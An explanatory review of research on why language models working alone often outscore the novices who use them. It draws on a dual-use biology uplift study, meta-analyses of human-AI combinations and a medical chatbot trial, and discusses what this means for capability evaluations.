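# Why language models can outscore the novices who use them, and what that means for interfaces and capability evaluations

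## The comparison and its terms

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a question or an instruction. Many people now use them for technical work in fields they never studied. Researchers have published hundreds of papers testing whether this helps, and on average it does. A smaller number of experiments also gave the same tasks to the AI system alone, and it often beat the people who were using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports this result on biology problems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

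It is surprising that novices using a language model can score lower than the model does alone. They could type in each question and submit whatever comes back, which would earn them the model's score. Those who do more than copy presumably expect to do better than copying, so we would expect them to score at least as well as the model.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, put this argument into mathematics for a question with two possible answers. The person has some evidence about which answer is right, and so does the model. Each body of evidence boils down to one number, a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive when the evidence favours the first answer, negative when it favours the second, and further from zero the stronger the evidence is. Write ℓ_H for the human's number and ℓ_A for the AI's. The person then answers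 according to the sign of

w_H ℓ_H + w_A ℓ_A

where the two w's are the weights she gives to her own evidence and to the model's. Copying the model is the special case in which w_H is zero, and ignoring it is the case in which w_A is zero. Both options are always open to her, so a person who chooses the weights as well as possible can never be less accurate than the model, or than herself unaided. She will in fact be more accurate than the model unless the model's evidence already contains everything she knows.

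In practice, people using models fall below that line, so the argument must rest on an assumption that is false for them. Most of the disagreement in this field is about which assumption that is.

### Who takes part in a study

Researchers call each group in an experiment an arm, and a study of this kind can have up to four.

The control group does the task without a language model, usually with ordinary internet search. Search is allowed because the comparison is meant to measure what the model adds to what anyone could already look up. Keeping language models out of this group is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, warns that search engines now include AI and that control participants can use a commercial chatbot at home after hours.

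The assisted novices can consult a model but don't have to, and they submit the final answer themselves. Some will barely use the model, but their scores still count. The usual comparison therefore measures the effect of offering people a model, which can differ from the effect of using one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the two effects separately.

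A novice is a person with little or no training in the task's field. Someone can be a novice in virology and a competent programmer, or a novice in biology with long practice at prompting language models, and Zhang and colleagues had participants of both sorts. These differences in background probably affect the results. A review of the biological risks, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the model's answers.

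In the model-alone arm, a language model receives the task directly, and no person steers it or chooses the final answer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the three arms a study needs at minimum, along with people alone and people with AI. The paper argues that without it, nobody can tell real collaboration from a person relaying the model's output.

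Some studies also test unaided experts, trained people who work without a model. Their score provides a human benchmark for the other results, since assisted novices could triple a very low score and still not outscore the experts.

Few experiments test the model alone. *AutoAnalysis* covers 1,955 measured differences between people with AI and people without it, and the experimenters also tested the AI by itself for only 171 of them. More than nine in ten of these comparisons therefore could not have shown whether the AI alone outscored the people using it.

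### Uplift, shortfall and synergy

The argument relies mostly on three comparisons between the arms. Uplift is the assisted group's score minus the control group's score. The shortfall is the model's score alone minus the assisted group's score. Synergy occurs when a person and a model together score higher than either does alone.

In an invented example, the control group answers 10% of a test's questions correctly, the assisted novices answer 30%, and the model alone answers 50%. The uplift (30% minus 10%) and the shortfall (50% minus 30%) are both 20 percentage points. There is no synergy, because the assisted novices scored lower than the model alone. "The model helps" and "the person lowers the score" are both true descriptions of this result, because the first compares the assisted novices with people who had no model and the second compares them with the model alone.

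Real experiments produce both this pattern and its reverse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis mostly of AI systems that predate today's language models, describes a set of experiments that changed only the task and kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same. The AI was better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews, and adding people lowered accuracy by a few points. People were better than the AI at classifying photographs of birds, and the combination was better than either alone.

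| Accuracy in % | People alone | People with AI | AI alone | Uplift | Shortfall | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 10 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 20 | none |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 69 | 73 | 14 | 4 | none |
| Bird photographs | 81 | 90 | 73 | 9 | −17 | 9 |

The shortfall is negative in the bird experiment because the people using the AI outscored it. The table also shows that synergy can't be inferred from uplift. Uplift was larger for the hotel reviews, where the combination scored below the AI alone, than for the birds, where it scored above it.

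People often settle for uplift because the AI is not allowed to do the job by itself, for legal or ethical reasons. The only practical question is then whether the person does it better with help. Where no such restriction applies, the 2024 meta-analysis points out that people "would just use the best of the two" if the combination were no better than either.

The same uplift can look very different depending on how researchers express it. Going from 10% to 30% is a gain of 20 percentage points. It is also a threefold improvement, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends using this ratio. The odds ratio, which divides the assisted group's odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by the control group's, is about 3.9. Ratios are sensitive to a weak control group. If the control group had scored 1%, the same assisted novices would have improved thirtyfold, and if it had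 scored zero, the ratio would be infinite. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues accept this and treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. Plain percentage points are easier to read, though, when comparing an uplift with a shortfall.

Meta-analyses use Hedges' g to pool experiments that measured accuracy, speed and quality in different units. It is the difference between two groups expressed in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If it were 20 points in the invented example, the 20-point uplift would be a g of about 1. In *AutoAnalysis* the average uplift is a g of 0.53, and the average difference between people with AI and whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, is −0.35. The second average comes from the small subset of experiments that tested the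 AI by itself, so one cannot simply subtract it from the first.

The word "uplift" suggests an improvement before anyone has measured one, so *Principles and Guidelines* prefers the neutral "treatment effect". *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 experts who have experience running such studies, calls the term a misnomer for the same reason but keeps it because people in AI policy already use it. The term's meaning also varies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* defines capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise, which is closer to the score of the model alone. In the sense defined above, uplift is an effect on people's performance, and it can be zero or negative.

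### What goes into the model's own score

The score of the model alone usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a fixed scoring method. Evaluators normally run benchmarks automatically, without human participants. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and useful for comparing models, but they give no direct evidence about users. As *Principles and Guidelines* points out, a high benchmark score does not imply that the people who use the model will do better on real tasks.

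A model's score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that evaluators use to draw out what it can do. They can word the instructions carefully, let the model search the web or run code, give it more computing time for each answer, or train it further on similar tasks. Suppose the invented model reaches its 50% with all of this and 35% with one plain prompt. The shortfall is then 20 points with full elicitation and 5 with the plain prompt, although the novices and the model are the same. Novices also elicit, whether or not they think of it that way, each time they decide what to type. Zhang and colleagues are referring to this when they remark that their participants "were not eliciting the strongest available contributions" from the models.

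A chat assistant answers and then waits for the person's next request, while an agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a sequence of steps without a person choosing each one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) makes a similar distinction for scientific work. An assistant operates under close human direction, while an agentic system splits a goal into smaller tasks, picks its tools, writes and runs software, inspects the intermediate results and changes its plan when something fails. The software around the model that makes this possible is called scaffolding. A novice who hands the whole job to an agent and submits what it produces still counts as an assisted novice, but she is doing something very close to copying.

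### Four explanations, and why the choice between them matters

The copying argument relies on four assumptions: (1) the person sees the answer the model would have given alone, (2) she weighs it correctly, (3) answering involves weighing evidence but no long chain of decisions about what to do next, and (4) both scores come from the same test under the same conditions. Each of the four explanations drops one of them.

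A novice using a model may score lower than the model alone because information gets lost in the conversation. She may leave out something the model needed or misread its reply, and so never have its best answer to consider. She may have that answer but give it less weight than its accuracy warrants (undertrust) or more (overtrust). The work may be poorly divided, with the novice directing steps that the model would have directed better. Or the comparison may be unequal, because the model tested alone had clearer questions, better prompts or more tools than the novices had.

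More than one of these explanations can apply to the same study, but they differ in what they can account for. Overtrust, for instance, can keep a user from catching the model's mistakes, but it cannot by itself make her score lower than the model, because a user who trusts the model completely will copy its answers and match its score.

The comparison matters for safety because AI companies have promised to check whether their models could help an untrained person do serious harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* quotes OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic's commitment to find out whether its models "significantly help" individuals deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Governments also rely on such checks. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the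 most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require developers to publicly report their evaluations.

Both promises are about uplift, the difference between how a person performs with the model and how the same sort of person performs without it. The model's own score is a tempting substitute because a benchmark takes hours, while measuring uplift takes months and many participants. The substitution would matter if the task in the invented example were dangerous and unaided experts scored 40%. Judging by the model's own score of 50%, anyone with an account would now have access to expert ability, but novices using the model score only 30%, which is below expert level.

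Which reading is safer to act on depends on why novices score 20 points below the model alone. If they describe the problem badly or overrule good answers, a better interface or advice to stop second-guessing the model could close most of the gap without any change to the model, and the 30% would be a poor guide to how novices will score next year. If the model alone had tools and prompts that no novice would come up with, novices could never have achieved some of that 50%, and an evaluator who treated it as what an untrained person can do would overstate the danger.

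## Evidence that models score higher alone

In February 2026 Zhang and colleagues published an experiment in which novices took hard biology tests with and without language models, and models took the tests alone. Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, ran the experiment with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. They wanted to know whether models would help an untrained person misuse biology, so the questions covered topics such as growing viruses, handling pathogens and assembling DNA. All the work was done at a computer, not in a laboratory.

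### How the biology study worked

Ten people with non-science backgrounds worked through six sets of short questions over two months. Most had studied subjects like English, film, sociology or psychology, though one had an associate's degree in computer science. They alternated between tasks with language models and tasks without, so both the assisted and the control scores came from the same ten people. Another 47 participants, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did the long coding tasks, usually one each. The researchers randomly chose which of these participants could use models.

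Assisted participants used a tool that connected them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through. These were among the strongest models available in mid-2025. Assisted participants could also send one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a long report, and used it on 37.5% of tasks. Control participants had ordinary web search with Google's AI summaries turned off. Everyone submitted a best guess and a confidence rating every half hour, and stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last guess. They had up to an hour and a half for most of the short questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task, a six-part virology design problem.

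Three of the sets use a strict form of multiple choice. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. With five statements, a random guess would be correct once in 32 tries, or about 3% of the time, so a score of 5% on such a test is close to chance. Experts answered under the same rule and could use anything except language models and colleagues, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, much less than the novices had.

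### The scores

| Task set | Tasks | Time limit | Control | Assisted novices | Experts | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 60 | 1.5 h | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 40 | 1.5 h | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 41.1 (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | 40 | 1.5 h | – | 25.3 | 32.5 | 49.2 (best) |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 1.5 h | – | 42.2 | – | 60.5 (best) |
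| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 18 | 4 h | – | 27.8 | – | 10.7 (average), 21.1 (best) |
| Long-Form Virology | 1 | 13 h | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |
| ABC-Bench, "Fragment" task | 1 of 3 | 5 h | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |

Scores are in %. The paper's text gives no figure for the cells with a dash, or for the eighth set, World Class Biology.

Novices scored higher with models than without them on seven of the eight sets. Experts attempted four of the sets, and assisted novices outscored them on three but scored lower on the MBCT.

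On most of the sets, however, the best model scored higher alone than the people using it did. They scored 24 points lower on the MBCT and 18 points lower on LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences. The model scores in these comparisons appear to be those of the best model on each test. A novice who knew which model was best on the MBCT and copied its answers would have nearly doubled her score and comfortably beaten the experts. For the VCT, which asks what has gone wrong in a virology experiment, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialities.

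There were exceptions. Assisted novices and models tied on the HPCT, but the model score there is an average over several models, and copying the best one would have scored above that average. Assisted novices clearly beat the models on HLE, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. Zhang and colleagues think this is because going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. The novices' 27.8% score equals five correct answers out of 18, and two fewer would have put them below the best model. A few participants had also found HLE questions posted online.

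On Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour problem, access to the models made no detectable difference to novices' performance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key research paper, which left little for a model to find. The assisted novices outscored the average model on this problem, but two of the four models refused most or all of the requests and scored zero on each refusal.

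Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than controls. This number is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them. These rounded accuracies give an odds ratio of 3.9, close to the published figure. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, or by roughly 12 percentage points. An odds ratio above 1 always exceeds the ratio of the two accuracies, and the gap widens as accuracy rises. On the HPCT, for instance, accuracy rose fourfold, while the odds ratio would be about 6.

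The adjusted 17% is also lower than every assisted score in the table, so it must be a statistical model's estimate for something like a typical person on a typical question. It is not directly comparable to the models' raw scores.

### What the novices did with the models

After each task, participants wrote about how they had worked, and Zhang and colleagues had language models sort these notes into categories. By that count, 93.5% of assisted novices used the models for research, and 80.5% asked them directly for answers to the key questions. 83.1% tried to verify a model's output at least once, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing the answers of different models. One participant working on a VCT question found that Claude's answer allowed water at some step, while Gemini's gave a reason why water might make the cells come loose, and went to outside sources to settle it.

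It is unclear whom these percentages describe. The paper bases them on its 57 participants, but no fraction of 57 or fewer people rounds to 83.1%. That figure matches 64 out of 77, and the other percentages also fit a total of 77, so the count may include some people more than once, perhaps once for each test they took.

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better, though they don't say how much better. This would happen if second-guessing a stronger model lowers novices' scores, but easy questions could also explain it. The models tend to agree with each other and be right on easy questions, so novices have little reason to doubt them. Deference and good scores would then go together even if deferring didn't raise scores.

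Access to models made novices more confident, and their confidence predicted their accuracy somewhat better, but it was still far too high. When assisted novices said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for equally sure controls. The assisted group rated the tasks as easier but expressed frustration more often in their notes. Zhang and colleagues tentatively attributed the frustration to long-winded replies and occasional failures.

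Participants were probably not good judges of what had helped them. When asked which form of assistance was most useful, 35% named explanations of concepts, 25% named finding information, and only 12% named error detection. In the notes, however, access to models raised the share of responses with a major correction by about 37 percentage points, but made no significant difference to how often people explained things or did research independently. Zhang and colleagues infer that correcting errors may account for more of the uplift than the help people valued most. The interval around the 37-point estimate is very wide, from 6 to 67, so this inference is tentative at best.

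The researchers think novices fell short because they had not learned to use the models well. They attribute part of the shortfall to the weak elicitation described earlier, and add that people often rely too little on a model that is better than they are. To distinguish these two failures, we would need to know how often a model gave novices the right answer but they submitted a different one. The researchers logged participants' queries but did not publish this count.

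The models' safeguards probably explain little of the shortfall, since only 10.4% of assisted novices mentioned trouble getting past them, though that figure excludes anyone who ran into a refusal and didn't write about it. Scale AI concludes in its summary of the study that risk depends on both a model's capability and how well people can work with the model.

### Older experiments in other fields

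All the scores on the short questions came from only ten people, so the result needs support from other evidence. There is a good deal of such evidence, though most of it comes from experiments outside biology.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested people alone, an AI system alone, and people using the system. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code, and the participants included doctors, students and people recruited online.

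People with AI did better than people alone, by what is conventionally a medium to large effect (Hedges' g = 0.64). They did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by a conventionally small effect (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07).

The second average combines two opposite results. In 249 of the 370 comparisons, the AI was better than people, and the combination scored 0.54 below the AI. In the other 121 comparisons, people were better, and the combination scored 0.46 above them. Uplift was also larger where the AI was stronger (0.74, against 0.40 where people were). So AI helped people most in the experiments where they would have done better to leave the task to it. Very roughly, its help closed a little more than half the gap between their unaided score and the AI's.

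The combination scored between the person and the AI when the AI was stronger, but above both when the person was stronger. Simple averaging would not produce this split, because an average of two scores never exceeds the higher one. More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to the person, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI.

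In the supplement to their preprint, Vaccaro and colleagues also compare the human-AI combination with the AI alone across all 370 effect sizes. The combination scores higher by 0.30, with an interval (−0.03 to 0.62) that only just includes zero, which does not suggest that people generally make an AI's results worse. The combination does worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was already better than the person, as it usually will be when a novice faces expert-level biology.

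The result also depended on the kind of task. The combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone when people chose between options or gave a number, but 0.19 above when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, too few to rule out an effect of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that creative work mixes a part that people do better, such as the initial idea, with a lot of routine filling-in that AI does at least as well. Most of Zhang and colleagues' biology questions ask people to choose between options, so both the kind of task and the balance of ability gave reason to expect a loss there.

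The average was slightly positive (0.11, not significant) when people sorted things into several categories, but it was −0.53 for yes-or-no questions and −0.81 for numerical estimates.

More surprisingly, expertise made no difference, with an average of −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. Trained people can therefore also score below the AI they are using, and the cause of novices' shortfall may not be unique to novices. Displaying the AI's confidence or explaining its answers made no significant difference either, although designers of such systems have spent much effort on both features.

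Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same 74 papers and argued that the experiments had given people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and never told participants which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with such feedback. The average g was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without. Neither average differed credibly from zero, but there was some evidence that g was higher with feedback.

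When the AI also explained its answers, the contrast was stronger, and the effect was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This makes sense, because an explanation is of little use to someone who never finds out whether it was good. But the 0.30 estimate is based on 24 effect sizes, its interval includes zero, and no experiment in the set varied feedback while holding everything else fixed. Studies that give feedback may differ in other ways, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that would settle whether feedback causes the difference.

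The biology study resembles the experiments they criticise. For most of its tests, the researchers who dealt with the participants did not have the answers, which kept them from influencing the results. It also meant they could not tell a novice whether she had been wrong the last time she overruled a model.

### Whether the pattern is fading

The 2024 averages may not apply to today's models. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that many of the older systems were simple classifiers, programs that assign each case to a category, and that the results varied greatly. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that almost 98% of the variation between effect sizes was not due to chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one system.

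The averages also changed with the year of publication. In the supplement, the average for the comparison with the better party was −0.56 for 2020 and −0.47 for 2021, then 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. The last two do not differ significantly from zero. In *Confirmation bias*, a study of how well people can check a model's answers, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note the lack of an overall effect in either direction for 2022–23.

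Better AI might be part of the reason, since the simpler "shallow" models averaged −0.59 while deep learning systems averaged about zero. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have started designing their studies to bring out synergy, and they warn that any progress was slow. Still, a reader in 2024 could reasonably have expected the losses to disappear as language models replaced classifiers.

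They persisted in *AutoAnalysis*, the automated update of October 2026, which draws on an almost entirely different set of experiments. In it, Vaccaro and colleagues report the averages given earlier, an uplift of 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61) and a difference of −0.35 from the better party (interval −0.52 to −0.18).

The second interval overlaps the one from 2024, so we can't safely conclude that results have got worse. But they evidently haven't improved steadily since the near-zero results of 2022 and 2023. One possible reason is that, as models improve, they outperform the people in more of the experiments, and such experiments had poor results before.

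In the update, people again gained more from AI when it was better than they were, and its advantage was concentrated in decision tasks, while people and AI did about equally well at creating things. People recruited through online platforms gained less than others.

The newer analysis also found larger uplift when the AI gave explanations, which had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Uplift was also larger when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, and their joint results compared better with those of the stronger of the two working alone. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments of this kind, with a positive but non-significant average effect of 0.22. In one of them, a program classified the images where its predicted accuracy was higher than a person's and passed the rest to the person. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 75%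 for the program alone and 67% for the person alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues ask readers to treat all of these as leads for future experiments. They tested each factor separately, but the factors overlap. Studies that divide the labour, for instance, may also use different tasks or more motivated participants. They also made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some differences may be due to chance.

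### How far to trust the update

AI agents did nearly all the work on *AutoAnalysis*. They started with a set of papers and followed citations forwards and backwards to reach 15,495 records. They screened the abstracts and kept 2,403 papers, then read those in full, kept 420, and extracted the numbers.

Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check rather than a proper reliability study. A second agent, built on a model from another company, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it examined. But two models can make the same mistake, and a relevant paper that the agents rejected early on would be missing.

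The −0.35 is less certain than the 0.53 because it comes from only 54 experiments. Leaving out the eight that differed most from the rest brings it to −0.20, still significantly below zero. Researchers may also be more likely to test the AI alone when they suspect it would do well, in which case the average would exaggerate how common the shortfall is.

Another reason to think both meta-analyses overstate the loss a little is that they compare the combination with the higher of two measured scores. When measurements are noisy, the higher score is often partly due to luck, so a combination exactly as good as the better party would appear slightly worse.

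Publication bias is less of a concern for the shortfall than for uplift. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when researchers publish successes and shelve failures. Neither found significant evidence of this pattern in the comparison with the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. Any such bias would probably favour studies in which people and AI do well together, which would make the shortfall look smaller than it is.

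A model that outscores people working alone does not always outscore the people using it. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, people talking with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. The participants credited techniques such as cross-examining the model. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly than those who sent only one. The same thing happened in a repeat of the experiment. People may just have sent more messages when the questions were harder, but the longer conversations did not visibly help.

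The gain could have come from a much simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and take the model's answers to the rest. Someone who does this will beat the model as long as she knows the answers to a few questions it gets wrong, even if she has no skill at judging its arguments. The strategy helps less as models answer more questions correctly, and it helps novices least because they know little about the field.

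## First explanation: information is lost in the conversation

A model working alone receives the whole task in writing, but in a conversation it receives only what the person types. A novice may not know which facts matter, so she may leave some out. She may then overlook the answer in a reply several paragraphs long.

Patients often can't tell which of their symptoms are important, so they may leave out ones that matter. Doctors interview patients for this reason, but a chatbot that simply answers the first message doesn't ask about what is missing.

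### The Oxford trial

The main evidence for this explanation comes from a randomized trial at Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine being the patient in a written scenario. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Each described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, and deliberately included more detail than the case required, so participants had to work out what was relevant.

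Participants chose a level of care from five options, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. The three doctors had all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, supplied the lists of relevant conditions. A participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

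The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally used at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website. Each group produced 600 responses, with at most two from any one person. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same two questions directly, 600 times per model.

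Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the level of care about as accurately as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%. Uplift was therefore negative for naming conditions and close to zero for choosing the level of care.

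Information lost in the conversation can explain why people with a chatbot scored below the model itself, but not why they scored below the control group, who had no chatbot. People with a chatbot relied much less on search, while comments from the control group suggest that many of its members used the National Health Service website. That website may have been a better source than the chatbot for naming a common condition.

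### Following the right answer through the conversation

Bean and colleagues searched every conversation for the conditions the model had mentioned, which makes it possible to see where the right answers disappeared.

| Cases with at least one relevant condition, in % | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 94.9 |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 | 68.6 |
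| Named in the user's final answer | – | – | – | under 34.5 |

The share of right answers falls by about 26 percentage points in the first step, from the model alone to the model in conversation, and by at least 34 more in the second, from the conversation to the user's final answer. About 72% of the right answers remain after the first step, and about half of those remain after the second (0.949 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34). The second loss is probably somewhat larger than measured, because some users may have named a relevant condition that the model never mentioned, and each of them would offset a user who ignored one that it did mention.

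To find out what caused the losses, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other nine, or 30% of the sample, the user added nothing. That is close to the 31% of all conversations in which the model mentioned no relevant condition, but the match may be a coincidence, since a sample of 30 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

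Several users also limited the model by asking mostly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have deliberately withheld symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations they focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario ("Saudi Arabia" in one case), and in one conversation they recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

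Two people gave GPT-4o very similar descriptions of the brain bleed, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so GPT-4o may have been responding to a real difference, although Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of inconsistency. The advice to lie down was still bad, because the symptoms both people reported were alarming enough, and a doctor would have asked how the headache started.

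*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and the ready-made cases in benchmarks. The interview normally fills this gap, and the paper tests whether a short instruction gets models to ask the key questions first.

Missing facts may not explain all of the first loss. The researchers asked the models to name all relevant conditions when testing them without users, but a user who asks whether to see a doctor can get sound advice that doesn't include a diagnosis. Such a conversation counts as a loss even if the user told the model everything. Adding a conversation also doesn't always lower performance this much. When another language model played the patient, 60.7% of its final answers contained a relevant condition.

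### Choosing among the suggestions

The second loss is harder to call a failure of communication, because the right condition was on the user's screen and she left it out of her answer.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. People named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right. They therefore did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

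People named about three conditions for every five that the models suggested, and even random shortening would lose some right answers. The averages imply that a conversation that mentioned any relevant condition usually mentioned just one. Choosing at random would keep that condition about 60% of the time, which would make people right in about 41% of all cases. They were actually right in under 34.5%. The 41% is a rough estimate because it treats every list as equally long. It is probably too high, since longer lists are more likely to contain a right answer, but a random choice from them is also more likely to miss it. Even so, there is little sign that people could tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

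Users also did not benefit much when a model mentioned relevant conditions more often. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in more conversations than the other two models did, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions, 0.34 to 0.43 per answer, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for users of GPT-4o.

Bean and colleagues describe this as a second breakdown in communication between model and user. That is partly fair, because a reply that clearly ranked its suggestions might have prevented some of it. But a person who reads the right answer and submits a different one has also given the right answer too little weight, which fits the second explanation, misplaced trust. The trial can't separate the two explanations because it shows which conditions appeared on the screen but not what the user thought of them.

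### How the scoring affects the size of the loss

The headline comparison of 94.9% with 34.5% is not quite fair to the users. An answer needed only one relevant condition, and wrong ones weren't penalized, so a longer list had a better chance. Users listed 1.33 conditions on average, which Bean and colleagues say makes the measure similar to requiring a single exact answer. The article doesn't report how many conditions the models listed when they worked alone, but a model asked for all relevant conditions can easily list half a dozen.

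The length of the lists could matter a great deal. If each suggestion had an independent 34% chance of being right, as in the conversations, a list of seven would contain at least one right condition 95% of the time. The models' suggestions were presumably better when they had the full scenario, so they would have needed fewer than seven. Some of the 60-point shortfall could still come from list length alone. This applies to both steps, since the models' lists may already have been shorter in conversation.

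The choice of care level doesn't have this problem, because everyone picks one of five options. On this question, GPT-4o working alone scored 64.7%, at least 20 points above its users, and Command R+ scored at least 11 points above its users. Llama 3, at 48.8%, was not significantly better than its users. Users of two of the three models still did worse than the model alone, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

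### The same questions with and without a person

Multiple-choice questions also avoid the problem of long lists. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer 396 questions by talking to a chatbot. They came from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and covered conceptual physics, moral reasoning and three levels of mathematics.

The researchers recruited 650 people online in the United States for the main study. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with the help of either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, and earned ten cents for every right answer. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question and couldn't copy and paste the question, but they could otherwise use the chatbot as they liked. To score the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full question and its answer options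 50 times, without further instructions.

| Subject | Model | People alone | People with model | Model alone | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | GPT-4o | 78 | 92 | 99 | 7 |
| High-school maths | GPT-4o | 41 | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| College maths | GPT-4o | 28 | 52 | 73 | 21 |
| Conceptual physics | GPT-4o | 55 | 84 | 97 | 13 |
| Moral reasoning | GPT-4o | 73 | 79 | 72 | −7 |
| Elementary maths | Llama-3.1-8b | 81 | 86 | 88 | 2 |
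| High-school maths | Llama-3.1-8b | 45 | 62 | 64 | 2 |
| College maths | Llama-3.1-8b | 40 | 46 | 41 | −5 |
| Conceptual physics | Llama-3.1-8b | 46 | 67 | 62 | −5 |
| Moral reasoning | Llama-3.1-8b | 79 | 72 | 49 | −23 |

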